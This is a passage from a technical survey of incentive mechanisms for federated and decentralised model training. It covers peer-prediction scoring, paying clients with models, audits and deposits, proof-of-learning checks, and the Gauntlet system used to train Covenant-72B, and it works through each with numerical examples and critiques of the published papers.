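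Both methods treat parameters as interchangeable tasks. To support this, Lv and colleagues compared two randomly chosen parameters and found no significant correlation between them and no significant difference in their distributions. Two parameters are weak evidence about a network with thousands or millions. If honest training usually raises the parameters in one layer and lowers those in another, a client that knows this pattern can agree with its peers beyond chance without training. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) handles unequal tasks by calculating chance agreement from the tasks used for the penalty. A simpler precaution would be to draw the penalty parameters from the same layer as the bonus parameter.

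### What the experiments measured

Witt and colleagues compared KFCA with exact Shapley values. Ten clients trained a small network on MNIST in five settings, some with skewed classes, unequal amounts of data, wrong labels or noisy images. On average, both versions of KFCA came closer to the Shapley values than the corresponding versions of Correlated Agreement, and they were orders of magnitude faster. However, ten clients with 10,840 images each would need 108,400 images, and MNIST has only 70,000, so some clients must have shared images, which makes it easier for them to agree.

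KFCA-QP was also applied to a production line that inspects circuit boards for missing components. Five clients trained on 672 images in total. The client with poor data received a lower reward, and the other four received similar ones. This shows that the method can run in a factory, but a test with so few images and only one client with poor data gives little evidence of how often the method would misjudge a client.

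The largest test used language models for general text, finance, medicine and computer code. Clients trained only adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a fixed model.

| What the client sent | Average score |
|---|---|
| An honest update | 0.21 to 0.45, depending on the area |
| An old update of its own | Lower than honest, and lower still the older the update |
| 75% honest values, the rest random | About half the honest score |
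| 50% honest values, the rest random | About a quarter of the honest score |
| Zeros or random values | About 0 |
| Every sign reversed | −0.37 to −0.46 |

The scores for partly random updates are lower than the theory predicts. Witt and colleagues describe the peer as honest, in which case a client that sends 75% honest values should earn about 75% of the honest score. The reported results are closer to what the theory predicts when both clients send partly random updates, which is 56% of the honest score if 75% of each client's values are honest and 25% if half are.

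Only two clients took part in each round, and all the clients' data came from the same distribution, which makes agreement easier. The researchers also chose the clients' behaviour in advance, so the test measured how KFCA scores different kinds of cheating but not whether the payments would make real clients work.

### Effort is a matter of degree

Like most of this theory, KFCA assumes that a client either does the work or doesn't. If a client in the two-label example can stop training early, its cost falls from 10 cents to 4 and its accuracy from 80% to 75%. Against a fully trained peer, its score falls only from 0.18 to 0.15. With β at 55.6 cents, it earns 8.3 cents and keeps 4.3 after costs, while a client that finishes training just breaks even. The last stage of training costs 6 cents and adds 0.03 to the score, so the server has to raise β to 6 / 0.03 = 200 cents to make it worthwhile.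 At that β, the server pays a fully trained client 36 cents for work that costs the client 10.

Dasgupta and Ghosh extend their result to partial effort, but only if accuracy and cost both rise in proportion to effort. Witt and colleagues consider clients that work on a random share of the tasks. If one of two clients works on half the tasks, the expected score halves, and if both do, it falls to a quarter. Neither case covers a client that stops early because the first passes over its data bring most of the improvement. Shnayder and colleagues leave richer models of effort to future work.

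### Shared mistakes and unusual data

The score of 0.18 also depends on the clients making independent errors. Suppose instead that both clients miss the same faint signs of disease and mistake the same harmless marks for it. Each is still right 80% of the time, but they agree on every scan and score 0.5. If one client collects better data and corrects half of its errors, its accuracy rises to 90%, but it now disagrees with its peer on 10% of scans and its score falls to 0.4. Liu and Wei prove that a more accurate client earns more in a two-label task, but only if the labels are balanced and the clients' errors are independent.

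Witt and colleagues argue that errors are independent because clients don't communicate while they train. But clients start each round from the same model and may inherit its mistakes. They may also use the same labelling software or make of scanner.

Unusual data cause the opposite problem. When reviewers asked whether their condition is realistic if clients hold different data, Witt and colleagues replied that it concerns the clients' reports, not their data, and that with two labels each client only has to be right more often than wrong. In a test on MNIST with five clients, the condition held for every pair at all five levels of difference between the clients' data. At the most extreme level, though, honest clients scored only 0.039, so the server would need a β of 256 cents to cover 10 cents of work.

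Payments that meet the condition can also be unfair. If a hospital that treats a rare disease is right on only 60% of ordinary scans, it scores 0.06 against a peer that is right on 80%, a third of what two ordinary hospitals score against each other. On scans of the rare disease, its peers may be guessing, in which case its expertise earns nothing. Witt and colleagues accept that the reward falls to zero when two clients have no knowledge in common, because neither can confirm the other's work. A server that needs the rare data would have to compare the hospital with another that treats the same disease, or pay it in some other way.

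### Copying the last update

Clients can also agree by using information they all get without effort. Shnayder and colleagues warn that students who grade each other's essays might judge them by length, which takes less effort than reading them and could even produce more agreement.

In federated learning, a client can use the shared model to produce a report without training. If it takes part in consecutive rounds, it can subtract the old model from the new one to see which way the average update moved each parameter, then send the signs of those changes as its own report.

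Suppose an honest client's signs are right 80% of the time, and raising and lowering a parameter are equally likely. If the last average update still gives the right sign for 70% of parameters, a client that copies it scores 0.12 against an honest peer, while a client that trains honestly scores 0.18. To make training worth 10 cents more than copying, the server has to set β at 10 / (0.18 − 0.12) = 167 cents. If the last average is right for 90% of parameters, copying scores 0.24 and beats honest training at any β. The last average can be more accurate than one client's update because averaging over many clients reduces noise. If every client copies it, all their signs match and each client scores 0.5.

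The adapter experiment tested part of this problem. Clients that reused their own updates from two to five rounds earlier earned less than honest clients, but still earned something. Witt and colleagues didn't test clients that copied the average update from the previous round, which may better predict what other clients will send.

The server can measure this risk because it also has the last average update. It can score that update against the clients' new reports as if another client had sent it. If the old update scores as well as the clients' own reports, no value of β will make training worthwhile for the clients.

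## Paying with the model instead of money

Most of the contracts so far pay clients in money. That requires a large budget and a clear dollar value for each contribution, as Wu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*. A group of hospitals may have neither, but training produces a model that all of them want.

*Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed paying clients with the trained model. Money paid to one client can't be paid to another, but the server can copy the model for every client at almost no cost. It can also give a weaker version to clients that contribute less. If every client received the same model, clients would free-ride, as in the earlier example where only the client with the lowest costs collected any data.

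Sim and colleagues weaken a model by adding random noise to the pooled training data. A federated server doesn't hold the data, so it has to weaken the model itself. *FedSAC* (2024) does this by removing neurons, the most important first. It measures a neuron's importance by how much the loss rises without it. A client that contributed little therefore gets a poor model that still has most of its parameters, and the client can keep training those parameters for everyone else's benefit.

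The server also has to decide how good a model to give each client. Sim and colleagues base this on Shapley values. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) counts relative gains instead of absolute ones, because counting absolute gains gives a client that raises a model's value from 80 to 95 more credit than one that doubles it from 10 to 20. But Karimireddy and colleagues note that the guarantees behind such rules assume clients will contribute the data they already have. Their method, accuracy shaping, aims to make clients collect more data.

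### How accuracy shaping works

Suppose the server knows what a sample costs a client, c, and can count the samples it supplies. Let a(m) be the accuracy of a model trained on m samples, and m* the number the client would collect alone. The server promises the client a model with accuracy

a(m), if m is at most m*

a(m*) + (c + ε)(m − m*), if m is between m* and m_max

a(m + everyone else's samples), if m is at least m_max

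where ε is a small bonus. Up to m*, each sample raises the accuracy of the client's own model by more than it costs, so the client needs no further reward. Beyond m*, its own data no longer justify the cost, and the server adds just enough accuracy to make each extra sample worthwhile. The promise ends at m_max, where it reaches the accuracy of the model trained on all the data.

No other rule can get more data from the client without making some clients worse off than they would be alone. Any rule has to offer an accuracy of at least a(m*) for m* samples, and at least c more for each further sample. It therefore reaches the full model's accuracy by m_max samples, and the server has nothing better to offer after that.

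Take ten clients like the lowest-cost one in the free-riding example, with the accuracy curve 0.95 − 2√(1/m) and a cost of 0.000001 per sample, measured in units of accuracy. As before, each alone collects 10,000 samples for a payoff of 0.93 − 0.01 = 0.92. Under accuracy shaping, with ε close to zero, each client supplies the m that solves

0.95 − 2/√(10m) = 0.93 + 0.000001 · (m − 10,000)

which is about 26,084. The table shows one client's choices when the other nine supply that amount.

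| Samples supplied | Accuracy from its own data | Accuracy of the model it receives | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.917 |
| 10,000 | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.920 |
| 20,000 | 0.936 | 0.940 | 0.920 |
| 26,084 | 0.938 | 0.946 | 0.920 |
| 40,000 | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.906 |

The client's payoff is the same anywhere between 10,000 and 26,084 samples, and the bonus ε makes it prefer 26,084. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium when clients would train even on their own. Every client then receives the full model, so the server never has to carry out its threat to give out a weaker one.

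The schedule depends heavily on the server's estimate of the cost per sample. If the true cost is 1% higher than the server assumes and the bonus is below 1%, each client stops at about 9,900 samples and gets a model no better than it could train on its own data. A 5% bonus protects against this mistake and reduces each client's contribution by only about 3%.

### Who gains from the extra data

| Terms | Samples per client | Accuracy | Payoff per client |
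|---|---|---|---|
| Each client trains alone | 10,000 | 0.930 | 0.920 |
| Everyone gets the full model regardless | 1,000 on average | 0.930 | 0.929 on average |
| Best for the clients as a group | 4,642 | 0.941 | 0.936 |
| Accuracy shaping | 26,084 | 0.946 | 0.920 |

Clients are no better off with accuracy shaping than they would be training alone. Their models improve by 1.6 percentage points, but the expense of the additional samples offsets the entire gain. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the benefit goes to the people who use the finished models, such as passengers in self-driving cars.

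The clients would prefer ordinary sharing, even with free-riding, because it saves them most of the cost. They would do better still if the server used its threat less harshly, giving the full model to anyone who supplies 4,642 samples and giving everyone else only the model their own data would produce. Clients would then have no reason to supply more or fewer samples, and each would have a payoff of 0.936.

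Moving from this gentler rule to full accuracy shaping raises accuracy by half a percentage point but lowers each client's payoff by 1.6 points. The change is worthwhile only if outsiders value accuracy about three times as much as the clients do. That is plausible for car safety but less so for hotel recommendations.

### Tasks too hard for one client

Accuracy shaping can also get clients to take on a task that none of them would attempt alone. If the task has difficulty k and the highest possible accuracy is a, a client's best payoff alone is

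a − 3(kc)^(1/3)

This is positive only if c is below a³/27k. Karimireddy and colleagues print the limit as a³/3k, which is nine times too high. Suppose the cost is still 0.000001 but the task is 100,000 times harder. Under the printed limit of 0.0000029, a client would train alone. But even the best amount of data to collect alone, 464,000 samples, would cost 0.46 and produce an accuracy of only 0.02.

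If n clients share the work, the limit becomes n times higher. Here four clients are enough. Each supplies about 505,000 samples, and together they reach an accuracy of 0.505. Ten clients would supply about 713,000 each and reach 0.71. The paper's condition on group size, n ≥ 32ck/a³, fits the corrected limit and also gives four. But it is also an equilibrium for every client to supply nothing, because none has a reason to start if the others don't. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the server could prevent this by committing to supply some of its own data.

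### When the server doesn't know the costs

Suppose that in the easier task, five of the ten clients have a cost of 0.000001 and the other five a cost eight times as high. A high-cost client working alone collects 2,500 samples and reaches an accuracy of 0.91. If the server knew each client's cost, it could get about 25,000 samples from each low-cost client and 6,900 from each high-cost one, and give all ten a model with an accuracy of 0.945.

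If the server doesn't know clients' costs, a low-cost client can claim to be a high-cost one, supply 6,900 samples and raise its payoff from 0.92 to about 0.938. Appendix B of the paper by Karimireddy and colleagues solves this with a schedule in which the quality of the model a client receives rises steeply with the data it supplies at first, then more gently. High-cost clients stop where the slope changes, while low-cost clients supply enough data to receive the full model.

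| Client | Samples supplied | Accuracy received | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cost | 4,286 | 0.924 | 0.890, the same as alone |
| Low cost | 24,750 | 0.945 | 0.920, the same as alone |

Now the server has to give the high-cost clients weaker models. It could give them the full model at no extra expense, but then the low-cost clients would supply less data. If the clients were ten hospitals, patients at five would get worse diagnoses so that the other five keep collecting data.

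The low-cost clients earn no information rent here, because there are enough of them for the server to insist on their maximum contribution. If they were rare, the server would do better to ask less of them so that it could get more data from everyone else. It should switch when the share of low-cost clients falls to about the ratio of the low cost to the high cost, which is one in eight here. The published formula gives one in nine, apparently because it uses the high cost where the derivation needs the difference between the two costs. The error is larger when the costs are closer together. If one cost is twice the other, the switch should come at a half, but the formula gives a third.

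### A menu of models

*Paid with Models*, by Wang and colleagues, extends the problem to any number of cost types. The server knows how many clients there are and how common each cost is, but not how many clients of each type have joined. Each offer in its menu pairs a required number of samples, m_i, with a model worth t_i on average. The server chooses the offers that maximise the shared model's expected accuracy.

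The participation and incentive constraints are the same as for a menu that pays money, with the value of the model in place of the payment. The additional constraint is that the server cannot give anyone a better model than the one all the clients have trained together. If n_j clients of type j join, then

t_i ≤ expected value of a model trained on Σ n_j m_j samples

where type i calculates the expectation knowing that at least one client of its own type is present. This constraint ties all the offers together. If the server asks high-cost clients for less data, the shared model gets worse, so it can promise less to low-cost clients too, and they will supply less in return.

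The server cannot promise a fixed accuracy either, because it doesn't know how good the shared model will be until it sees who has joined. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, it instead promises a fixed share of the shared model's value. Suppose the shared model is equally likely to be worth 80 or 90, and an offer promises a model worth 68 on average. Since 68 is 80% of the shared model's average value of 85, the client receives a model worth 80% of the shared one, either 64 or 72.

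In the best menu, the clients with the lowest costs always receive the full model. The server never gains by excluding a type of client, although a server that pays money sometimes does. It can always offer an excluded client the model that client would have trained alone, in return for the data the client would have collected alone. The client loses nothing, no other client prefers that offer, and the server gets extra data while giving up nothing by providing the model. The proof assumes that joining is free and that all clients would get the same accuracy from the same amount of data.

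### What the simulated menus offer

Wang and colleagues calculated the best menus for clients that value a perfect model at 100. In the case of two types, with costs of 0.02 and 0.01 per unit of data, a high-cost client alone would use 716 units and have a model worth 69.6, while a low-cost client alone would use 1,149 units and have a model worth 75.6. (These numbers follow from the accuracy formula only if the 4 printed inside a square root in the paper is moved outside it.) Under the menu, both types contribute more data and get better models than they would alone. If most clients have high costs, the server often does best by making everyone the same offer. Hidden costs reduce accuracy most when there are few clients and the two types are about equally common.

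Three more simulations had ten clients and five equally common types.

| Costs per unit of data | Without the menu | Notable result with the menu |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 to 0.2 | Every type trains alone | The lowest-cost type contributes less than it would alone |
| 0.4 to 1 | No type trains | All types contribute and get models of decent accuracy |
| 0.001 to 0.5 | Only the cheaper types train | The highest-cost type supplies 104.3 units for a model worth 52.2 |

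The first result occurs because the lowest-cost clients would switch to the next smaller offer if the server asked them for more data. The incentive constraints can therefore conflict with the aim of getting as much data as possible from every client, which accuracy shaping achieves when the server knows their costs.

The simulation shows that a small client can obtain a model it would never have trained, but not that the client profits from it. Wang and colleagues present this third result as a benefit that trickles down to small clients, but 104.3 units at a cost of 0.5 each come to 52.15, which is almost exactly what the model is worth. This follows from their theorem that the highest-cost type only breaks even. A client with a cost of 0.001 would use about 5,500 units alone and reach an accuracy of 88%, so the server usually has a far better model that it could copy for the small client.

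These are calculations from the theory, not tests with trained networks or real participants. They also become harder as the group grows, because the server has to consider every possible mix of types. Ten clients of five types can form 1,001 mixes, and a hundred clients can form about 4.6 million.

### Clients receive the model during training

A server can't withhold a model that clients already have. In ordinary federated learning, participants get the new model every round, as Tu and colleagues note, so a client that leaves shortly before the end keeps a model nearly as good as the final one.

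The server has to start rationing accuracy before training ends. In *Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2022), the server scores clients' uploads in every round and sends back models of different quality. Wu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues also give each client its own model in each round, partly because clients may abandon training if the reward comes only at the end. In *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025), clients have to buy new versions of the model. A client may train only on a version from the last few rounds, so one that can't buy an update eventually has to leave.

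Rationing can make training less effective, because federated averaging works best when all clients start a round from the same parameters. A client that starts from a weakened model may send back a less useful update. *FedSAC* gives clients parts of the same network to limit this problem. Secure aggregation also makes rationing harder, because the server can still send out different models but can't tell from the updates which client deserves which one.

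Clients can also copy models. In the example with hidden costs, a low-cost client could give or sell its full model to a high-cost one. The high-cost client would then have no reason to supply the extra data, and the low-cost client might prefer to buy a copy too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of resale and suggest treating the reward as a service, where the server keeps the model and answers clients' queries, less accurately for those that contributed less. But hospitals would then have to send patients' scans to the server for every diagnosis, which may be unacceptable to those that chose federated learning for privacy.

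### When clients are rivals

Accuracy shaping assumes that a client cares only about its own model. Suppose two clients take part, with the same accuracy curve and costs as before. Each supplies 20,000 samples, receives a model with an accuracy of 0.94 and has a payoff of 0.92, the same as it would get by training alone. If they compete for customers, each also loses something when the other's accuracy rises from 0.93 to 0.94. Even a tiny loss would make them prefer to train alone, because they gain nothing under the schedule to offset it. If a one-point rise in its rival's accuracy hurts a client half as much as a one-point rise in its own accuracy helps, the server can ask for only about 14,000 samples from each.

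*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) studies firms that compete through the quality of their models. A firm's profit is its share of customers multiplied by its precision, the chance that a visiting customer accepts its offer. In the simplest case, customers divide between firms in proportion to precision. Suppose firm A has a precision of 60%, firm B has 40%, and a model trained on both firms' data would reach 66%.

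| Arrangement | A: precision, market share, profit | B: precision, market share, profit |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 60%, 60%, 0.360 | 40%, 40%, 0.160 |
| Both get all the data | 66%, 50%, 0.330 | 66%, 50%, 0.330 |
| Equal gain | 66%, 60%, 0.396 | 44%, 40%, 0.176 |

Full sharing produces the highest total profit, but A would refuse because it would lose its lead. Under the equal-gain contract, A gets all of B's data and B gets only enough of A's to reach 44%. Their market shares then stay the same and both profits rise by 10%. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that such a contract always exists in their model. They also prove that firms do best by declaring all their data if each additional sample improves precision by less than the one before.

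A test of the contract used hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia and models that predict which of 100 groups of hotels a customer will choose. Calculated profits rose by 8% for two unequal firms with an easy task, and by up to 68% for several similar firms with the hardest task. The measured precision curves didn't fully meet the condition for honest reporting, but a single firm could gain at most 0.04% by hiding data. The precision figures come from real data, but the profits depend on the assumed formula for market shares.

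The contract also relies on a trusted central pool that receives a copy of every declared record, so firms cannot claim data they don't have. A federated server could try to reproduce the equal-gain outcome by giving B a weakened model, but it would lose that safeguard.

Other models of competition differ on how much the weaker firm should receive. In *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (2024), the stronger firm's revenue falls as its rival's model improves, so the stronger firm may leave the collaboration. If only the weaker firm shares its model, both firms' revenues rise, even though the weaker firm still has only its own data. A less one-sided scheme in the same paper earns both firms more. *MarS-FL* (2021) offers the more optimistic argument that better models for all firms can attract new customers to the market. In the example of A and B, A would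 accept full sharing if it enlarged the market by at least 9%.

### Which clients still need money

Model rewards suit a small group of organisations that need the same model, cannot build a good one alone and serve different customers. Hospitals in different regions are a natural example, provided the server can count their contributions and stop them from passing the model on. In such a group, the server needs no budget, and even a client with high costs can obtain a useful model.

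Phone owners are much harder to pay with the model. According to *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022), a phone that takes part may never receive the improved model, because its owner might disconnect it before the server selects it again. If the company later ships the model to every user in an app update, owners who contributed nothing also get it.

Some clients have no use for the model. A company that labels scans, for example, doesn't diagnose patients. A hospital that treats a rare disease may want a model for its own patients, but a shared model trained mostly on other patients may not help it. The server would have to pay such clients money or train a separate model that they want.

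Money is also necessary when the server wants more data than clients will contribute in return for a more accurate model. In the example with ten clients, no model can exceed an accuracy of 0.95, so with accuracy alone the server cannot get more than 30,000 samples from one client, however many others join. Close rivals may also need money to make up for what they lose when their competitors improve.

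Wang and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the server keeps the finished model, sells services based on it and pays the clients from the proceeds. Every payment then reduces the server's profit, so the result that the server should never exclude a costly client may no longer hold.

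## Checking the work and contracting over many rounds

Test scores and comparisons with peers discourage free-riding indirectly. The server can discourage it more directly with audits, in which it picks some clients at random, examines their work closely and refuses to pay those that fail.

### How many clients to audit

Suppose a client earns 10 cents per round and can save 4 cents by skipping the training. An audit catches 80% of the clients that skip it, but also wrongly fails 10% of honest ones. Skipping therefore raises the chance of failing an audit by 70 percentage points. If the server audits a share a of the clients, and a client that fails loses L cents, honesty pays when

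a · (0.8 − 0.1) · L ≥ 4

If a client that fails an audit loses only its pay, L is 10 and the server has to audit 57% of clients. If each client also puts down a 30-cent deposit that it forfeits on failing, L is 40 and the server has to audit only 14%. The table assumes that one audit costs the server 8 cents.

| | No deposit | Deposit of 30 cents | Same deposit, and a second audit before anyone fails |
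|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clients audited | 57% | 14% | 16% |
| Chance that an honest client fails | 5.7% | 1.4% | 0.16% |
| Loss when it does | 10 cents | 40 cents | 40 cents |
| Average loss to an honest client | 0.57 cents | 0.57 cents | 0.06 cents |
| Cost of audits per client | 4.6 cents | 1.1 cents | 1.4 cents |

The deposit saves the server money but doesn't reduce the average loss of honest clients, who lose less often but lose more each time. Whatever the size of the deposit, their average loss is 4 · f / (d − f) cents, where d is the share of shirkers that an audit catches and f is the share of honest clients that it wrongly fails. Halving the rate of wrongful failures to 5% would cut the loss to 0.27 cents, while catching 90% of shirkers instead of 80% would cut it only to 0.50 cents. A second audit helps so much because it removes most of the wrongful failures, if the two audits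 make independent errors. But a hospital that fails the first audit because its patients are unusual will probably fail the second audit too.

When audits deter all shirking, every client that fails an audit is honest. The server then earns 40 cents each time it wrongly fails a client, so a neutral party should hold the deposits and decide disputed cases.

Published accuracy measures don't always give the two error rates used in this calculation. *SENTINEL* (2026) places trusted verifiers between machines that each train one part of a large model, and reports F1 scores above 90%. The F1 score combines the share of cheats caught with the share of accusations that are correct, so it depends on how common cheating is. The audit in the example has an F1 score of 84% if half the clients cheat, but 43% if only 5% do.

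A deposit is also useless if the audit can't distinguish work from idleness. In *DeRelayL* (2026), participants take turns improving a model and get their deposits back once the result passes a performance check. A lazy participant can pass by adding a little random noise to the model it received, since this hardly changes the model's performance. Rewarding only the best results doesn't fully solve this, because a participant who only added noise may, by luck, score higher than one who trained.

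### Rerunning part of the training

The server can also repeat some of the computation instead of testing the result. In an early version, called proof of learning, the client saved copies of its model as it trained. A verifier then reran the steps with the largest changes and allowed small discrepancies, since training involves randomness. Attackers learned to hide false steps within that tolerance. The method in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead fixes the random choices in advance and reruns steps picked at random. It is designed to make cheating unprofitable rather than to catch every cheat.

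Suppose the training in the example has ten stages, so skipping one saves 0.4 cents, and the server reruns one random stage exactly. A client that skips three stages saves 1.2 cents but has a 30% chance of losing its 10 cents of pay, an expected loss of 3 cents. Savings and expected loss both grow in proportion to the number of stages skipped, so skipping any number loses money on average. This check requires the server to rerun a tenth of the training. With the deposit of 30 cents, it could rerun one stage for slightly more than one client in ten, or about 1% of all the training.

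Zhao and colleagues prove a similar saving for their protocol. For training with E passes over the data, the share to be rerun scales as (log E)/E without a deposit, and as 1/E with one comparable to the reward. For 100 passes, these shares are about 5% and 1%, ignoring constant factors.

The verifier also needs an incentive to check. If clients never cheat, a verifier can report "no problems" without looking, which economists call the verifier's dilemma. Zhao and colleagues counter it with a capture-the-flag protocol, in which the verifier looks for planted flags as well as real cheating. According to *SEDULity* (2025), a related design that takes penalties from a security deposit, adding flags may reduce the chance that checking a falsified stage exposes the cheat from 100% in the original scheme to 50%. The server then has to check about twice as many stages or double what a cheat stands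 to lose.

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a network where each participant trains a few layers of a language model and earns a fixed amount for each unit of work. A validator monitors one participant without its knowledge, repeats its calculations and compares the results. Participants can't try a better training method of their own, because the validator has to reproduce their work.

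### What a proof of training can certify

The server could rerun a hospital's training only if it had the hospital's scans. Two techniques let it check the training without them. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a client prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the inputs, though Zhao and colleagues call such proofs extremely inefficient for machine learning. Trusted hardware, which Google's newest system uses, signs a statement of which program it ran, and the server accepts an update only if the approved program produced it.

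| Check | What the checker needs | What it certifies | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning random stages | The training data, the random choices and saved copies of the model | That the client ran those stages as agreed | Whether the data are real, correctly labelled or useful |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof that is very costly to produce | The same, without revealing the data | The same |
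| Trusted hardware | Confidence in the chip and its maker | That the approved program ran on some input | The same |
| Testing the update | Each client's update and a validation set | That the update improves the model on that set | How the client produced it |

A trusted chip stops a hospital from running one training pass and claiming five, but the hospital can still run five passes over invented scans and get a valid signature. If the hospital published a digital fingerprint of its dataset before training, it couldn't swap the data later, but any bad labels would remain. These techniques also can't check how carefully the hospital labelled its scans, because labelling happens before the certified program starts.

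Researchers outside federated learning are also interested in such checks. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research group FAR.AI, describes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them. Topics included trusted hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and recomputation.

### Gauntlet, a system that pays strangers to train

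*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the few mechanisms tested with real payments. The mechanism, Gauntlet, runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in digital tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could help train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. The participants, called peers, trained on public web text and uploaded their updates, which a validator scored.

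The validator measures the model's error on a random sample of text before and after applying a peer's update, and scores the update by how much the error drops. These scores vary a lot from round to round, and the validator can test only five peers in each. It therefore ranks those five and feeds the ranking into a rating system like those used for competitive games, which estimates each peer's strength over time. With 25 peers, each would face this test in about a fifth of the rounds. The validator also runs checks that need less computation on more peers, and penalises late or missing uploads and models that are out of sync.

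All peers can read each other's updates, so one could copy an update instead of training. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of text in every round. An update from a peer that trained on its portion should reduce the error more there than on random text. The validator keeps a running average, μ, that moves towards +1 when this happens and towards −1 when it doesn't. A peer that passes 70% of these comparisons ends up with a μ of about 0.4, while a copier passes about half and ends up near zero. The peer's score is

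score = μ · rating

so a copier earns little even if the copied update is excellent.

To turn scores into pay, the validator subtracts the lowest score from every score, squares the results and divides the budget in proportion. Scores of 7, 4, 2 and 1 become 36, 9, 1 and 0, which gives the best peer 78% of the pay and the worst nothing. Squaring is meant to stop someone with ten processors from enrolling ten weak peers instead of one strong one. But two half-size peers still earn more than one full-size peer if each one's score is less than 29% lower, which can happen when extra computing brings diminishing returns.

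Subtracting the lowest score also lets a peer raise its pay by enrolling a second identity that deliberately does badly. If the peer with a score of 1 adds an identity that scores −5, its main identity receives 12% of the pay under the published formula instead of nothing. A registration fee would make this less attractive.

### From 1.2 billion to 72 billion parameters

The training ran for 20,000 rounds, and each new model combined the updates of the 15 top-scoring peers with equal weight. Lidin and colleagues compared the resulting Gauntlet model with one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. The two did about equally well on three standard tests: the Gauntlet model scored 51.0%, 71.4% and 59.2%, and the conventional model scored 51.0%, 71.9% and 58.9%. The Gauntlet model learned faster during the first half of training, which suggests that some peers processed more data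 than the standard program required.

This is good evidence that strangers will do useful work for such payments, but weaker evidence for the details of the scoring rule, because no run tested simpler payments for comparison. Lidin and colleagues couldn't measure how much data the peers used. They estimate between 100 and 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 120 billion for the conventional model, so the peers may have needed much more data for the same result. In a separate simulation, a peer that trained on twice as much data received a clearly higher rating, and one that was three steps behind received a lower one.

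*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) later used Gauntlet in a much larger run, to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 peers took part over the run. On average, 24.4 were active in a round and Gauntlet used the updates of 16.9, with a limit of 20. Some of the unused updates looked copied or poor, but others may only have exceeded the limit, so these figures don't give a rate of cheating.

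The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 65.6% for Meta's similarly sized LLaMA-2-70B. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with 80.6% against 84.3%. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023 and trained it on nearly twice as many tokens. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Import AI, described the finished model as one that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

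Anyone could join in principle, but each peer needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which cost about $50 an hour according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*. *Orion-100B* also reports training a 100-billion-parameter model, but on only 1.1 billion tokens and 48 processors that the organisers had chosen. The same group had earlier tried to train a 15-billion-parameter model with open participation, but the attempt collapsed almost immediately from overload and attacks. Covenant-72B therefore remains the stronger test of paying unvetted peers.

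By June 2026, the part of Bittensor that had hosted Gauntlet was running a simpler contest. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, participants trained challengers to the current best model, and a challenger replaced it only if the reduction in error was statistically robust. Such a contest can be run without a theory of how each participant worked, but only 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded over 70 days.

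### Public data and private updates

Unlike a federated server, Gauntlet does not have to deal with hidden differences in data quality. All peers draw on the same public text, so only their effort is hidden. The validator also has the portion of text assigned to each peer, so it can test whether the peer trained on it. A hospital's scans are private, so a federated server can't assign them or compare the effect of the hospital's update on them with its effect on other scans.

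The validator also reads every update, which is harmless when the text is public. Hospitals would want to hide their updates with secure aggregation, and the server could then test only the sum of a group's updates. If the sum from ten hospitals tested badly, the server couldn't tell which hospitals had skipped training, and failing all ten would punish up to nine honest clients.

Trusted hardware could avoid this conflict. A program inside the protected chip could decrypt each update, test it, and release only the sum of the updates and a pass or fail result for each client. The clients would have to trust the chip and inspect the program. Even a pass or fail result reveals a little about a client's data if the server can choose the test.

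### Reputation as a deposit

When clients take part in many rounds, future earnings can replace a deposit. Suppose a client makes a profit of 1 cent per round and the server permanently expels anyone who fails an audit. With thirty rounds left, expulsion costs the client about 30 cents on top of its pay, so the server again needs to audit only 14% of clients. In the last round the client has no future profit to lose, so the server has to audit 57%.

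Permanent expulsion is harsh on honest clients, though. With a 14% audit rate per round, about half of them would fail at least one audit in fifty rounds. A second audit before failing anyone lowers that share to about 8%. Expulsion is also a weak deterrent if a client can return under a new name, so newcomers have to pay to join or earn less until they have a record.

Many designs instead use a gradual reputation score. In *MURIM*, Madabushi, Wasif and Cho (2025) check whether a client's response time fits the computing power it reported and whether its updates look like those of other clients. They combine evidence from past rounds into a reliability score that affects the client's reward. They remove clients whose score falls below a threshold. Their tests used 100 clients, 10 of which were liars.

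| Clients' data | Threshold | Liars that remained, on average | Honest clients removed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, similar across clients | 0.10 to 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits, different across clients | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits, different across clients | 0.10 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Income records, different across clients | 0.10 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Income records, different across clients | 0.30 | 0 | 10.0 |

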